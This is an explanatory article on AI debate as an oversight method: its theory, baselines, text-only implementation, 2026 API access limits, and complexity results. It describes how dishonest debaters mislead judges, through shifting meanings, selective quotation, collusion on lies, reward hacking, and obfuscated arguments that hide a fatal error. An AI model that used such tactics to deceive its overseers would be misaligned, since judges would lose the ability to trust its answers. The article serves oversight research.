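# AI debate as an alignment protocol with black-box access to models

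## What AI debate is and what black-box access means

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that are better than people at a given task. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the field concerned with supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone.

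*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses legal contracts to illustrate the problem. Suppose a company wants to train a language model to write long, high-stakes contracts. Someone has to label each contract the model produces as good or bad, which means establishing that every passage is correct. This takes a lawyer's judgement because no formula can settle it, and having a lawyer read a whole contract carefully for one training label would be far too expensive. In a debate, the lawyer would read much less. One model submits the contract, another attacks a passage such as the termination clause, and the lawyer rules on that passage after hearing both models.

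Debate as described above doesn't require anyone to look inside the models, which is useful because most people can't. The most powerful models run on their makers' own computers, and outsiders can only send a query and read the response. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes this as black-box access. It is enough for some parts of debate, but others are impossible without deeper access, and how much that matters depends on what the debate is for.

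### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues begin with existing ways of teaching machines. If a person can demonstrate a task, a model can learn by imitation. If the task is too hard for the person to perform but easy to recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, the model can learn from human ratings. Those ratings become unreliable when the person cannot tell good work from bad, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed, and so might the replies to them. In debate, the two sides therefore keep criticising each other's arguments until the judge knows enough to decide.

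The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's instructions are in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The debate is zero-sum because the judge has no independent test of honesty. If the rules rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, the pair could collude on a consistent set of lies.

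AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, and self-play (training a model against copies of itself, as Go programs do) might find that strategy.

In a toy example of the game, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had stopped at any earlier point might have chosen for a bad reason, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of disagreement rather than listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. If Alice switches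 from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her first proposal.

A debate can be short because it follows only one path through the full case for an answer, which is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The path counts as evidence about the whole tree because two strong opponents chose it, each looking for the other's weakest spot. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect debaters, short debates let a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class.

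Debate depends heavily on holding debaters to their claims. Suppose the debate concerns a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice claims that its first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check. If Alice is wrong, she cannot switch to another lemma, because she committed to where the *first* error was. The only experiment in the 2018 paper shows the same effect. The judge was a small image classifier that identified 59.4% of handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the debate.

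Unlike a courtroom or school debate, the proposal doesn't require anyone to defend a falsehood. Both debaters may give the same answer, and a debater who finds one real flaw in the other's case does not need to rebut the rest. In many later experiments, one debater (the proposer) offers an answer and the other (the critic) examines or attacks it.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and that a debate that follows one path may pass over a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They also noted that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Chen and colleagues add that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. Equal ability is easier to arrange than truthfulness, because the same model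 can play both sides. Truthfulness has to come from the incentives, and experiments have to test whether it does.

### What debate has to beat

A judge who answers correctly after a debate might have done so without it, so experiments need baselines. In direct judgement, the judge sees the question and a proposed answer but hears no arguments. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and nobody contradicts it. Consultancy is the more informative comparison because the judge still hears explanation and persuasion, and only the opponent is missing.

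*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) orders these options by how much the judge model reads. First, the judge tries to solve the problem itself, which gives a rough idea of how hard the problem is. Next, it grades the proposer's answer after seeing only the problem and the answer. Then it also reads the proposer's defence of that answer, and in a debate it reads a critic's arguments as well.

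Some experiments assign the consultant an answer to defend, even one it would never have given, which can make consultancy look weaker than it is. In open consultancy, the model defends its own conclusion. Elasky and colleagues use the open version and let their critic agree with the proposer. If debate beats open consultancy, that is better evidence that the critic is useful than if it beats the assigned version.

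Debate before a judge differs from multi-agent discussion, which is often also called debate. In multi-agent discussion, several models exchange answers over a few rounds and then take a majority vote to produce a better answer. There is no supervisor, so the method's successes and failures provide little evidence about whether a person could oversee a model that knows more than they do.

### Three things to do with a verdict

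The most immediate use of a debate is to help a judge make a current decision, without changing the models. For example, a lawyer might listen to two models argue about a contract and then decide whether to sign it.

The judge's verdict of correct or incorrect can also serve as a label for training a model later. Elasky and colleagues study this use of debate, with debaters and judges that they prompt but never train. Approving a wrong answer is then the worse error, because it teaches the future model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

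The original, more ambitious plan was to train the debaters themselves, using each verdict as the reward for the arguments that produced it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward, and reward hacking is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. One model played both generator and critic on mathematics problems and learned from both roles, while a weaker judge model stayed fixed. In the 2018 design, the system can answer questions without a debate once training is over, because it has learned to give answers that would withstand an opponent's criticism.

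For black-box access, the most important difference is between training models through debate and prompting already trained models to argue. The 2018 claim is about debaters that learn from losing, which prompted models don't do. Prompting experiments can therefore show whether current models' arguments help a judge, but not whether training through debate makes a model more honest.

### Levels of access

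*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-, grey- and white-box access, following security research and software testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same three grades. For debate, it helps to divide access into five grades.

In the strict sense, black-box access is text-only, meaning a user sends the model text and reads its text replies. Charnock and colleagues also count access as black-box if the user can read the model's written reasoning.

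Some interfaces also return token probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to possible next words. In a debate, these are mainly useful for measuring the judge's confidence. A judge model that answers "Alice" may have put 95% on that word or 52%, and the text alone does not show which. With text-only access, the probability can be estimated by asking the judge many times and counting its answers. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate and used the share of votes as the reward, so a debater with six votes out of eight received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The estimate is coarse unless the judge is called many times. If the true probability is *p*, the share of *n* independent votes has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which for an evenly split judge is about 0.18 with eight votes and 0.05 with a hundred.

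Black-box access may soon be the only option for the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at its release, returns no log probabilities and accepts no custom temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's replies are. Companies have a motive for withholding log probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues explain.

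Fine-tuning through a provider's service lets a customer change a model without access to its weights. In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, which can be another model. The service samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and updates the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. A debate judge could in principle serve as the grader. But the prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the method best suits training one debater against arguments written in advance, which falls well short of two debaters improving together. OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can create no new jobs from 6 January 2027. The only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, had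 a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

Access to weights and gradients removes these limits. A researcher can calculate how to change each of the model's parameters to make a winning argument more likely, and can run any training procedure. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone with enough hardware has it for models whose weights are public.

Internal activations are the values a network computes between input and output. Ordinary debate doesn't use them, but Irving and colleagues suggested a variant in which each debater sees the other's activations from earlier turns. They expected this to make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily trivial to refute.

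These levels of access are only roughly in order of strength. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that access to weights is strictly stronger than access to token probabilities, since anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities, and that access to probabilities is stronger than access to text. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly on that scale, because a customer can alter a model and still see only its text. Anyone with the weights can also get the activations, but activations are listed last because they offer a different kind of evidence from anything a debater writes.

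| Part of a debate | Least access that suffices | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing arguments | Text only | Nothing essential |
| Giving a verdict | Text only, or no model at all if the judge is human | Nothing essential |
| Grading confidence | Text only, by repeating the verdict and counting | Token probabilities give a figure without repeated calls |
| Choosing strong arguments | Text only, by sampling several and having a judge score them | Token probabilities make the scoring cheaper and finer |
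| Updating the debaters | A provider's fine-tuning service, within its limits | Weights and gradients let both sides learn together |
| Checking an argument against the debater's internal state (optional) | Internal activations | |

These requirements apply to each participant separately. Kenton and colleagues needed full control of their debaters' weights but only sampled verdicts from the judge. A researcher could use the same arrangement to train an open-weight debater with a closed commercial model as the judge. Two closed models can also argue in plain text before an open judge whose token probabilities the researcher can read.

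### The other black box

Theorists of debate also use "black-box access" to mean access to human judgement rather than to a model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) represents human judgement as an oracle, a function 𝒪 that takes a question *u*, written as a string of *n* bits, and returns 0 or 1. Querying 𝒪(*u*) means asking a person to judge that one question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same setup, in which the debaters and the judge can all query the oracle, and the aim is to solve a broad class of problems with few queries.

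A person is treated this way because, as with the contract, a lawyer can say whether a clause is acceptable, but nobody can write down the complete rule the lawyer applies. Chen and colleagues explain that classical methods for checking a powerful machine's work assume the computation has an exact mathematical description, so those methods do not carry over when some of its steps consist of asking a lawyer.

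Black-box access to the human and black-box access to the model are independent. A laboratory that holds all of its model's weights still cannot inspect the reasoning inside the lawyer's head, and can only use a limited amount of the lawyer's time. An outsider with text-only access to a model that does arithmetic can check its answers with a calculator, without any human judgement. A proof that debate needs only a few queries to a human therefore leaves open how much access anyone needs to the models.

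## Running a debate with text outputs alone

To run a debate by text alone, a researcher needs a judge, a model to play the debaters and a short program that passes messages between them. The program keeps the transcript and includes in each request whatever the recipient should see, so the models don't have to retain information between requests.

### One debate, request by request

Suppose a company wants to know whether a long supply contract lets the supplier raise prices in the first year. The debaters get the contract and the judge doesn't, a set-up known as information asymmetry. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this set-up with questions about science-fiction stories. With their rules, the contract debate would go like this:

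1. The program takes the question and two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and assigns one to each debater.
2. It sends each debater the rules, the contract and its assigned answer. Each replies with an argument of up to 150 words.
3. The program checks the quotations, adds both arguments to the transcript and sends the transcript back for the next round. Three rounds take six requests.
4. It sends the judge the question, the answers and the finished transcript, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form such as "A" or "B".
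5. It asks for the verdict again with the debaters' places swapped.

That makes eight requests, all in plain text. Khan and colleagues used token probabilities to pick the strongest of many sampled arguments, but the debate itself works without them.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of debate on their code and logic tasks, and that later rebuttals had no measurable effect on the judge. Their shortest version takes three requests, one each for the answer, the critique and the verdict.

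### Who defends what

Assigning positions guarantees that the debaters disagree. It also suits experiments, because the researcher knows that one of the two answers is right and that a judge who guesses will score about 50%. But someone has to supply a plausible wrong answer, and one debater has to argue for it.

Models don't always argue well for the side they are assigned. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lists a refusal to argue for the wrong answer among the problems the company wanted to rule out before training debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) worried that, because developers train models to be truthful, a debater with a false claim to defend might exploit vague wording until both sides were saying the same thing. They therefore tied each specific claim to a broader stance. For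 example, a debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

With open positions, a model starts from its own answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues first asked the debater model the question directly, then had one debater defend that answer and the other oppose it. This is closer to how people would use debate, and it lets researchers measure how often a judge accepts a model's own mistakes.

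Neither arrangement works for a task with no list of answers, such as writing a program. In the proposer-critic format, the proposer writes a solution and the critic decides whether it agrees. Elasky and colleagues had the critic commit to a stance before either side argued, and neither could switch afterwards. Both could win or both could lose. A critic may wrongly agree, in which case the judge never hears the objection.

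For the supply contract, a researcher testing the judge would probably assign "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other. A company that only wanted the answer would do better to have a proposer read the contract and a critic check the proposer's conclusion.

### Rules for the exchange

In the 2018 design, the debaters take turns, so each can reply to the other's latest point, but one of them speaks last. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns instead, because earlier work had shown that alternating turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. Khan and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues also used simultaneous turns. The program sends both debaters the same transcript and adds their replies only when it has both. New claims in the final round still go unanswered, but this favours neither side.

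In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, the debaters never saw each other's arguments. Earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds, so each debater wrote one statement that tried to anticipate objections. This is a reasonable fallback for weak models, but it prevents the debaters from narrowing their dispute to a point that the judge can check.

Debaters also need a private place to reason. Khan and colleagues gave them a scratchpad, a marked part of the reply that the other participants never saw, and the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues also kept the debaters' reasoning private. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, turned off its debaters' reasoning to save money. Critics started listing flaws immediately, then found that several of them weren't flaws, so the judge had good reason to be suspicious by the time a critic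 reached a real one.

A judge who cannot see the contract needs protection against invented quotations. The debaters put quotations between special tags, and a program searches for the exact words in the source. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds them and as unverified if it doesn't, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Anthropic's version was so strict that it rejected even quotations with innocent copying errors. An accurate quotation can still mislead. A debater might quote "the supplier may raise its prices" and leave out "with the buyer's written consent". The program would verify the quotation, so the opponent would have to supply the missing words.

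Word limits counter model judges' tendency to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words. Each debater got 150 words per round, while a consultant arguing alone got 300, so the judge read the same amount under either protocol. Carro and colleagues set the limit at 100 words per turn to keep human judges' attention. The program can count the words and request a new reply if one is too long.

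Model judges can also favour an argument because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues found strong position biases and had the judge assess each debate in both orders. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders had little effect on accuracy. Both findings could hold, because if the right answer comes first half the time, a preference for first place helps about as often as it hurts. Average accuracy may then hardly change even when individual verdicts depend on the order. Swapping the order takes only one more request, and a judge that changes its verdict after the swap was not really persuaded by either side.

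### Cross-examination

A debater can win by making an ambiguous claim and choosing its meaning later. Suppose the debater for "no" argues in round one that the contract caps the price for a year. In round three its opponent points to a fuel surcharge, and the debater replies that it meant only the base price. The judge can't tell whether that was the original meaning. Asking the debater doesn't help much, because it has now seen the whole exchange and can work out which answer favors its side.

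In cross-examination, the program questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds. It cuts the transcript at the end of round one, sends it to the same model with the same instructions, and asks whether the cap covers surcharges. It then adds the question and reply to the full transcript. If the copy answers that the cap covers every charge, the judge has evidence that the debater changed its meaning under pressure.

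With text-only access, it is easy to return a model to an earlier point in the debate, which can't be done with a human witness. The request contains all the model's information about the debate, so deleting the later rounds is enough.

The copy has to be the same version of the model as the original debater, so the program should call a fixed version rather than an alias such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", because OpenAI regularly changes the model behind it. The original debater may also have settled what it meant in reasoning that the provider withholds, in which case the copy has to work it out again. Replies vary from one request to the next, so it is safer to question several copies. If three answer that the cap covers surcharges and two answer that it doesn't, the original claim was probably too vague for the judge to give it much weight. Agreement among the copies shows only that the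 model answers consistently, and its answers may still be wrong.

Experiments have mostly tested something simpler than questioning a fresh copy of a debater, a practice that also appears in proofs about debate. In what Khan and colleagues call interactive debate, the judge can question either debater after each round, and everyone sees the questions and replies. Elasky and colleagues left out such questions after preliminary tests found no significant effect on accuracy. But the debaters answering those questions have read everything so far, so the results don't show whether questioning a fresh copy would help.

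### Turning verdicts into scores

One verdict is enough to settle the question about the contract, but the judge's confidence also matters when verdicts serve as rewards or when someone wants to rank many arguments. Anthropic's 2023 training runs used the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. A debater's reward was the logit for its own answer minus the logit for its opponent's. People with text-only access have two substitutes for logits.

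Experimenters who see only text can estimate the probability *p* that the judge favours a given debater by asking for the verdict many times and counting how often that debater wins. A single verdict, scored as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has variance *p*(1−*p*). Averaging *k* independent verdicts divides the variance by *k*, so the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*k*).

Eight verdicts allow only nine scores, from 0/8 to 8/8. If the judge is evenly split, the standard error is about 0.18, so a score of 5/8 is hard to tell from a tie. With 100 verdicts the standard error falls to 0.05, and halving that would take 400.

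Ties become a serious problem when there are many answers to rank. If fifty answers had true probabilities of a favourable verdict spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, about 24 of them would have a perfect score after eight verdicts each, and picking the best would mean choosing among those at random. After a hundred verdicts each, only two or three would still have a perfect score. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment chose judges that return token probabilities. Its experiments sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes 50,000 complete debates per problem. A hundred verdicts on each debate would have meant five million calls to the judge.

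Repeating the verdict many times is affordable for a single debate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A verdict that takes 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output therefore costs 4 cents, and a hundred cost $4. Debate is meant to work with a weaker judge, so the verdicts could also come from GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model that costs a hundredth as much per token. A hundred verdicts from Luna cost about the same as one from Astra.

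Each verdict has to come from a separate request, so that the judge cannot see and repeat its earlier answers. It also makes sense to have each debater speak first in half of the verdicts, which averages out the judge's bias toward a speaking position.

The other substitute is to ask the judge how confident it is, which takes only one request. Carro and colleagues asked their judges, both people and models, for a confidence score from 0 to 100 before and after each debate. The score may not mean much until someone checks its calibration. To do that, a researcher runs debates on questions with known answers, collects the verdicts the judge gave with about 80% confidence, and sees whether about 80% were right.

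The Brier score, which Khan and colleagues used for their human judges, combines calibration and accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that the verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A judge who always claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A judge who always said 50% would get the same score, so the first judge's overconfidence cancels the benefit of its accuracy. The researcher could correct for this by reading "90%" as 70%, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. Ties can also recur here if the judge keeps giving the same few round numbers.

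The share of repeated verdicts that favor an answer needs the same check before anyone treats it as the probability that the answer is true. It measures how consistently the judge reaches that verdict, and a clever argument for a false answer can persuade the judge all eight times.

### What providers allow in late 2026

OpenAI's limits on token probabilities affect more than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must not request log probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning. They can't do this with Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A researcher could therefore try to get token probabilities by using one of these three as the judge, but it would have to give its verdict without reasoning first.

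Even where a provider offers token probabilities, they can be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reported that they could get the probability of the word the model chose, but that requests for the probabilities of several alternatives produced server errors. The alternatives aren't necessary when a debate judge has been told to answer "A" or "B". If it puts 80% on "A", nearly all of the remaining 20% should be on "B".

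Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets customers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. The service ignores requests for log probabilities and returns one reply per request, so a hundred verdicts take a hundred requests. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1. This does no harm here, because repeated verdicts are informative only if the judge's answers can vary. According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Google's OpenAI-compatible service had a similar gap in its support for log probabilities, but that thread concerned Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model, and Google's native interface may differ.

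Open-weight judges avoid these limits. Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 argue through Anthropic's ordinary paid service and used open-weight models such as Qwen3.6-35B as judges.

Fine-tuning is harder to get. OpenAI doesn't offer it for GPT-6 Astra and is winding down its older fine-tuning service. In July 2026, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will be available only until their base models are retired, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027.

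Other companies still sell fine-tuning, though not necessarily for their best models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists several of Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, as available for fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service.

A researcher can get better arguments from a model without fine-tuning it. Khan and colleagues adjusted their debaters' prompts to raise the debaters' win rate. A researcher can also sample several arguments and submit the strongest, or add transcripts of lost debates to the prompt. These methods change what the model reads or which of its replies the judge sees, but not its weights, so if the researcher removes the improved prompt, the model will argue as it did before.

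## What proofs show when the judge can only be queried

The procedure for a text-only debate does not by itself guarantee that the honest side wins. Theorists look for such guarantees by using idealised mathematical models of the debaters and the judge to work out which questions a debate can settle and how much effort it takes. Their results concern the rules of the debate, so they hold whether or not anyone can see inside the AI models.

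### Why an opponent helps

Suppose the amount of work a judge can do grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions this judge can answer alone form the class P. If a model gives the judge evidence, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, a judge who could never factor a huge number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

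Evidence from one model is good for showing that something exists, but much less useful for showing that nothing does. Suppose a company asks whether any wording of a price clause would rule out every increase in the first year. One model can supply a wording, but the judge would then have to consider every possible reading of it. If an opponent supplies the most damaging reading, the judge checks only that one, because if the best opponent's reading is harmless, so are all the others.

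Irving and colleagues express this with a function *H*, the judge's ruling. A judge alone computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*. With one model supplying evidence *x*, the judge can settle whether some *x* makes it say yes, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). With an opponent who replies *y*, the judge can settle whether some *x* makes it say yes whatever the reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each extra turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is short because every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this alternating kind, and the formula describes a game between one player who picks the *x*'s and another who picks the *y*'s.

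One example is counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For *n* = 40 that means about a trillion candidates, too many for the judge to check. Alice states the total and how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after 40 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether that last number is prime.

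Irving and colleagues called these results analogies because no real model can play perfectly in every PSPACE problem. In the prime-counting example, Bob must know which half contains the error, which may require him to count the primes himself.

### How little the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem allows the judge to read the entire debate, which could be very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of it the judge needs to read. They count queries, each of which reads one bit of the transcript or the original input.

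Suppose the answer comes from a computation with 1,024 steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step. If her final answer is wrong, at least one result doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that step. The judge reads the ten bits of Bob's number, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, for a total of thirteen queries. In general, checking a computation of *s* steps takes log₂(*s*) + 3 queries, so doubling the number of steps adds only one query.

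The same method can shorten any other debate, because judging a transcript is also a computation. Alice writes out the judge's reasoning step by step, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that O(log *n*) queries are enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, where *n* is the length of the input. Conversely, any problem that a debate can settle with so few queries is in PSPACE, provided the judge may also use a fixed advice string of modest length for each input size.

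Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at about 20 for an input of a million bits. If the answer depends on every bit, no debate can use fewer, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three. The number can be higher because it depends on the length of the judge's computation, with 23 queries for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Most of those queries only read Bob's step number, and the judge still assesses just one step.

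This saving means more work for the debaters. Alice has to write out the whole computation, and the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. She also has to know exactly how the judge works to write out the judge's reasoning. She can know this about a short program, but not about a lawyer or a commercial model that returns only text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges as an open problem.

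### Judgement as an oracle

The oracle model assumes nothing about how an opaque judge works, so a proof must hold whatever answers the judge gives. This requirement is demanding, and some of the best-known theorems about checking a powerful machine's work do not meet it.

The theorem IP = PSPACE would make the second debater unnecessary if it applied here. It shows that a judge who can ask random questions can check any PSPACE claim with a single untrusted prover. The method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas also have values when *x* is 5 or 12. Those values have no logical meaning, but the judge can use them to catch lies. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one will almost certainly give a wrong value at a random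 point.

Suppose one step of the computation is to ask a lawyer whether a clause is acceptable. A computer stores the clause as a string of zeros and ones. To use the arithmetic method, the judge would need the lawyer's opinion of a "clause" in which some of those digits are 5 or 12, but no such clause exists. If the step were a program instead, the judge could convert its code into polynomials, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that doing this for a person would mean reading the code behind human judgement.

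Two competing debaters don't need the arithmetic. Alice and Bob choose real clauses and real readings of them, and the judge only asks the lawyer real questions. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE therefore works unchanged with any oracle. Bob finds the lie because he wants to win, so debate doesn't need the random points that catch lies in the single-prover proof.

Chen and colleagues still hope to do without an opponent. They designed single-prover proofs that work with an oracle if either the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's replies are wrong, or the oracle has a simple algebraic structure. Human judgement probably lacks that structure, but the error-tolerance condition is plausible, and the latest debate protocols include a similar one.

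An oracle captures the limits on what people can explain, but not on what models can compute. Irving has said that in protocols even more powerful than ordinary debate, the judge's work stays modest while the provers may have to do unbounded work in the background. Earlier experiments with people showed that debate can go wrong when the debaters cannot do that work.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts they couldn't fully trust (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The team had people debate physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Workers recruited online were poor judges, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly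 and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges were careful but still needed the debate.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the tricks that dishonest debaters used and the rules the team added to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the team made them state explicit claims and picked one for the next round. Others made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the new rules let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion. To stop debaters from changing what a word meant, the team added cross-examination, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for a fresh copy of a model.

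Cross-examination also made debate more powerful in theory. Copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers have to reply as if they were all reading from the same huge document, of which the judge sees only a few lines. With perfect debaters, this extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose supporting evidence is exponentially long.

One dishonest strategy still worked after every change to the debate rules. A debater could build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

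Their method for building an obfuscated argument works even in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things: "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, it is the second, and if *A* is false, it is the first. Bob can't tell which to attack. When he picks one, Alice defends it in the same way with another uncertain statement. After ten levels there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false, and checking one at random would find it about once in a thousand tries.

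Factoring gives a more natural example. Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, has no factors except 1 and itself. Bob can run a fast test that proves it has others without revealing what they are. Alice then claims that there are no such factors below some value *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can't say which without learning something about the factors, and numbers of this kind are so hard to factor that encryption systems have relied on that difficulty.

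Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics arguments, where a correct argument also became long when the debaters had to explain it to a layperson. In the honest arguments they published, about 30 claims made up less than half of each tree, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point of physics. A dishonest debater could say that a true argument probably had a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would say about a false one.

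The evidence that this happens often is informal. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they gave no success rate. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had checked this systematically. Barnes and Christiano also said the trick was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many easier ways to cause confusion. Still, the experiments showed that people could produce these arguments about ordinary questions without cryptography.

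Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only on conclusions that the debaters themselves could verify. This severely weakens the theory, because it shrinks the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, roughly the questions with a proof short enough to write out and check in full.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both the honest debater and the judge need only reasonable resources. An obfuscated argument works because most of it stays unwritten until Bob chooses where to look. In doubly-efficient debate, the transcript contains the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can check each step, so Alice cannot hide an error.

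The human has to do very little work. In the theory, the debaters can question the oracle too. In practice, Bob would predict the lawyer's answers, find a step he expects the lawyer to reject, and ask the lawyer a single question about that step.

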